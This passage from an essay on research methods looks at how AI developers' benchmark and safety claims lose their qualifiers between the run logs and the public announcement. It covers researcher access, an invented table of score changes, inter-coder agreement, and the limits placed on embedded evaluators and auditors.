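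The developers wanted what they called "gold standard" conversations between lecturers and teaching consultants. They first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might damage trust between lecturers and consultants. They then staged a few conversations, but these took too long to clean up. Finally, they had 18 experts type answers to a simulated lecturer and collected over 130 dialogues, which they still regarded as a gold standard. They used these to generate 1,000 artificial dialogues to train the chatbot, but didn't have time to evaluate the artificial ones directly.

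Each decision was sensible, but the phrase "gold standard" stayed in use after the plan it first described had been dropped. Someone who read only a final description of the chatbot would probably imagine real consultations. Here the loss of qualifiers that Latour and Woolgar described was observed as it happened, and an interview at the end of the project might easily have missed it. However, the team was tiny and had no rival about to release a better chatbot.

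*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) covers people closer to the leading companies. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge by examining online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk have formed one community, whose members work in industry, universities and policy organisations. If so, the people who rule out a capability and the outsiders who check their judgement may share assumptions that neither group would think to question. But the study didn't observe such a decision inside a developer, so it can't show that shared assumptions changed the outcome.

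### Why so few researchers get in

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies handle issues such as fairness, privacy and safety. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, and the review describes practice in generative AI as "substantially under-studied". It recommends longer fieldwork and research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but notes that access is a significant constraint. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

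Companies have good reasons to refuse researchers access. Run logs can reveal how a model was trained, and draft announcements describe products that rivals don't know about. A company preparing to sell shares also has to control what it says about unreleased models.

When a company does agree, it will usually want the researcher to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and its staff may be bound by confidentiality agreements too. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but their employers. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their objection that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. Exaggerating a benchmark score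 might not be illegal either, so those laws might not protect an employee who told a researcher about it.

The company may also want to approve the draft. Suppose researchers study ten companies and reach unfavourable conclusions about five. If three of those five block publication, readers will see five favourable studies and two unfavourable ones, and will think that 71% of companies were judged favourably, even if every published study is accurate. Researchers can reduce this bias by announcing every study when it begins.

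People in a small team are hard to anonymise. A manager will recognise "an engineer who reran the benchmark in June" even if outsiders don't. A researcher can leave out people's jobs and employers, but that makes the evidence harder to judge. Researchers also depend on the host for their next visit, and after three months with a team they may not want to embarrass anyone.

### Following one score to the announcement

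If a developer nevertheless lets a researcher follow M's score on benchmark B, she should draw B at random from the evaluation team's list before anyone has run it, because the company would probably pick a straightforward case. She should also write down which documents she will collect, what counts as a qualifier and when the study ends, and deposit this plan outside the company. Kalkar and colleagues propose similarly that outside evaluators record their plan before testing, justify any later change, and report exploratory findings separately from planned ones.

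From the run logs and the record of configuration changes, she could reconstruct a history like this one, which is invented:

| Step | What changed | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First run, on an early snapshot | 270 of 500 | 54.0% |
| 2 | Longer time limit | 285 of 500 | 57.0% |
| 3 | 20 faulty tasks left out, without a new run | 282 of 480 | 58.8% |
| 4 | Highest effort setting | 298 of 480 | 62.1% |
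| 5 | Same settings, on the snapshot customers will get | 290 of 480 | 60.4% |

The announced score is 62%. It rose by eight points between the first and fourth steps, though the model did not change. For each step, the researcher would note who asked for the change and whether they had already seen the score. Engineers have a better reason to raise the time limit if the model was cut off mid-task than if 54% looked low, though they may have both reasons.

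The last step is harder to judge. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the small drop may be due to chance, and printing the older figure isn't obviously dishonest. The researcher can tell from the logs that the newer result existed, and might learn from the minutes of review meetings whether anyone discussed it. Neither source is enough to establish whether the team would have kept the older figure if the newer one had been higher. To find that out, the researcher would need to check, across many scores, whether teams update them more readily when they go up.

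She would then compare every version of the sentence, from the engineer's first note through the draft tables to the system card and the announcement. The qualifiers she tracks might include the snapshot, harness, time limit, effort setting, number of attempts, excluded tasks and margin of error. She would code each qualifier as kept, weakened, moved to a footnote or dropped, and record who made any change and why.

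Communications staff will often say that they cut a qualifier to save space. A researcher can test this, because some qualifiers make a score more impressive, such as "at the first attempt" or "without tools". If space is the real reason, staff should cut these about as often as qualifiers that make a score less impressive.

A second person should code the same drafts without seeing her results. Simple agreement between the two can mislead when most qualifiers disappear, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

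κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders mark 80% of the qualifiers as dropped and 20% as surviving, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.53. A kappa that low would be a reason to clarify the coding rules on a trial set of drafts before coding the real ones.

Researchers need to record separately who raised each objection, what evidence they had and what happened next. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking, and found that some concerns ended up in the design, while others were narrowed, deferred or never acted on. These outcomes are useful categories for such a record. For example, an engineer might object that M had trained on tasks like B's. The team could change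 the sentence, add a footnote about two suspicious tasks, promise to investigate after the release, or carry on. Counting only the objections that changed the text would miss most of these responses.

The researcher should interview people within days of a decision, with the log at hand, because people asked months later tend to remember the reason the company eventually gave. She should also ask them before the release what result would make them withdraw the claim.

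To learn whether B was typical, she needs the company's unpublished results. Suppose the company ran 60 tests, M beat its main rival on 30, and 13 of the 15 results in the announcement are wins. If the company had picked the 15 at random, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance of getting 13 or more wins. But companies don't pick at random, and may prefer tests that customers know. The researcher could ask the communications staff to rank the tests by importance before they see any scores, then compare that ranking with the published list.

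People who know that someone is counting qualifiers may keep more of them. Researchers could get some idea of this effect from drafts for the previous release, written before anyone expected a study. The history of one score can show how a qualifier disappears, but to learn how often this happens, researchers would need dozens of scores from several companies.

### Cheaper ways to study the same claim

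| Method | Access needed | Likely bias | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a score inside the company | Logs, drafts, meetings and staff | Staff behave better when watched; the host influences what is published | Who changed the claim, when and for what stated reason? |
| Interviews with former staff | People willing and legally free to talk | Grievance, loyalty and faulty memory | What pressures did people notice? |
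| Coding published documents | None | Discarded results and early drafts are missing | Which qualifiers reach the public? |
| Outside re-tests | The same model, tasks and enough money | A different harness or too little elicitation | Does the score hold under other conditions? |

These methods are most useful in combination. Someone could code a few hundred announcements, pick the claims that lost the most qualifiers, and rerun the tests behind them. If a model's score fell by ten points in another harness, this would show that the omitted details mattered, but not whether anyone at the company knew it. A former engineer might remember giving a warning, and the company's records could confirm it, but without those records readers would have to weigh her memory against the company's denial.

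### Could embedded evaluators do it?

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 may not see such records, even if they have wide access to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends first assessing the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether models are aligned. An evaluator with this remit could examine a safety claim closely without ever seeing a draft of the sentence about programming.

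Publication soon became a point of dispute. Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

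Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. Both companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was to have employees observe the evaluators at work, but few engineers would tell a researcher in front of a colleague that their manager had asked for a better number. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would make it harder to compare how the companies treat similar claims.

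Even limited editing can remove what researchers need in order to study claims. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the same Reuters story, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said that their main findings remained. That may be enough for a safety report, but someone studying how companies word their claims would want to publish both versions, as METR did with its review of Anthropic's risk report.

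In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their terms differ widely. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but its account of these restrictions comes largely from the announcements.

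Letting the company choose the interviewees is probably the most damaging restriction for research on claims. If 5 members of a 20-person team doubt a score, a random draw of 6 interviewees has an 87% chance of including at least one doubter. A company that picks the 6 can leave out every doubter without lying. Evaluators could draw the names themselves and report how many of those interviews the company refused.

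Researchers also have little time. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Szymanski had twelve weeks to follow a team of three.

Independent auditors might eventually find out more. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims using governance records and staff interviews as well as tests, and could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of the scheme's four levels of assurance, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

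Kalkar and colleagues add version and configuration records to the list, which a researcher would need to reconstruct the history of a score. They want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, and auditors to be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding it. No such system exists yet. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed organisations to assess the largest developers every six months, but only for catastrophic risks. The assessments would cover rule-outs but leave out most claims about programming or mathematics.

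An auditor also differs from an ethnographer in asking whether the evidence supports a claim, and may not care who softened a sentence if the final version is accurate. Kalkar and colleagues also note that evaluators and company staff often share friends, careers and ideas about risk, as Ahmed's study of the safety community would suggest. A sociologist with no ties to the field would bring different assumptions, but would need longer to understand the logs.

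Companies could let such a person join an audit team to follow one randomly chosen claim, with the right to publish how its wording changed. If that seems too risky for a new model, they could begin with a retired one, because its drafts and run logs should contain fewer secrets still useful to competitors.
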